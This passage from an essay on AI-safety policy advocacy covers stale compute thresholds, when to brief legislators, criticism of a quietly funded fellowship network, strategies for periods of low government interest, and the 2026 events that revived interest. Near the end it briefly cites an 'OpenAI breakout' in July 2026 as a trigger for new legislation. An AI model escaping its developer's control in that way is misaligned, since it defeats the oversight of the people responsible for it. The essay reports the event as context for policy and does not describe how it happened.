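A written proposal does not decay in this way, because it stays on file when its author leaves and a new official can read it in an afternoon. But it can go out of date. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that definitions based on training compute may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 could be matched three years later with about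 1.3 × 10^25, well below a 10^26 threshold. Even so, changing the number in an old draft is much quicker than writing a new draft.

The case for earlier briefing is therefore strongest for 2021 or 2022. State legislators were already opening emails about AI by then, and most of the officials briefed would still have been in their jobs when ChatGPT came out. Briefings in 2017 would have had less effect, as Musk found with the governors, and might mainly have helped the advocates. Doug Ducey asked Musk a good question about what sort of regulation he wanted, and more meetings of that kind might have pushed somebody to write an answer.

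### Publicity and its enemies

Some publicity did help, as Siebe Rozendal argued in reply to Barnett. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "alignment with human intent" comes from the vocabulary of earlier writing on AI risk. The former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute said that some people at the United Nations had begun to think about AI risk because they had read *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. But books and papers are a slow, restrained form of publicity. They don't show that a mass campaign would have worked in 2018, when the public had nothing like ChatGPT to try.

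Karnofsky's fear of hostility came true, though not quite as he had expected. By autumn 2023, several researchers who studied present harms were publicly attacking the focus on catastrophe. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that this focus would lead to policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write Biden's "AI Bill of Rights", thought Congress would give the subject its attention only once, and briefly. He asked, "if you only have one shot, what do you do?" His question is a good argument against premature outreach, because a hearing on a vague warning might use up attention that Congress could otherwise give to a finished proposal later.

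These critics objected to an expensive network that had quietly put its people into important offices, not to early alarmism in the press. "It's all kind of hidden," Venkatasubramanian said. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of the fellows' backers. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board and Matheny was a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so critics could easily argue that the network's proposals would help the company. Open Philanthropy rejected this, saying that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on companies like Anthropic.

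The quiet approach thus avoided the trouble Karnofsky foresaw in 2016 but caused a different problem later. When Cruz looked for a reason to attack the order in 2024, he found one in RAND's funding and its unpublished drafts. Capacity building still has the best record of the three kinds of outreach, but it would have been easier to defend if the funders had disclosed more from the start and someone had made time for those conference visits in 2019.

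### When governments stop listening

The same choice came up again after the Paris summit of February 2025, when official interest in safety had dropped. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London set out three responses. The first was to make better arguments, either to officials directly or to the public in the hope that voters would put pressure on officials.

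The second approach was to take the level of interest as given and look for policies that reduce the risk and also serve goals governments already have. Whittlestone's examples were technologies that defend against AI's dangers, such as faster vaccine development; government teams that monitor what AI can do, which also help ministers who care mainly about growth or national security; and preparation for emergencies such as a wave of AI cyberattacks on power or water supplies. The overlap has to be genuine, and Whittlestone warned against introducing safety policies under false pretences. Horizon's critics had come close to accusing it of this.

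The third was to expect interest to rise and fall, and to prepare for the next rise by drafting rules that had no chance of passing at the time. Whittlestone thought a "stunning new capability" or a highly visible failure might trigger that rise, possibly within months. No single organisation could do all three well, so the advice was to divide up the work.

Both triggers came in 2026, with Mythos in April and the OpenAI breakout in July. In June, after Mythos, President Trump issued an order that Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called his administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. The FRONTIER Act followed within days of the OpenAI breakout. Nobody writes a bill like that in a few days, so its sponsors must have had most of it ready. Blumenthal and Hawley had less ready when ChatGPT took them by surprise.
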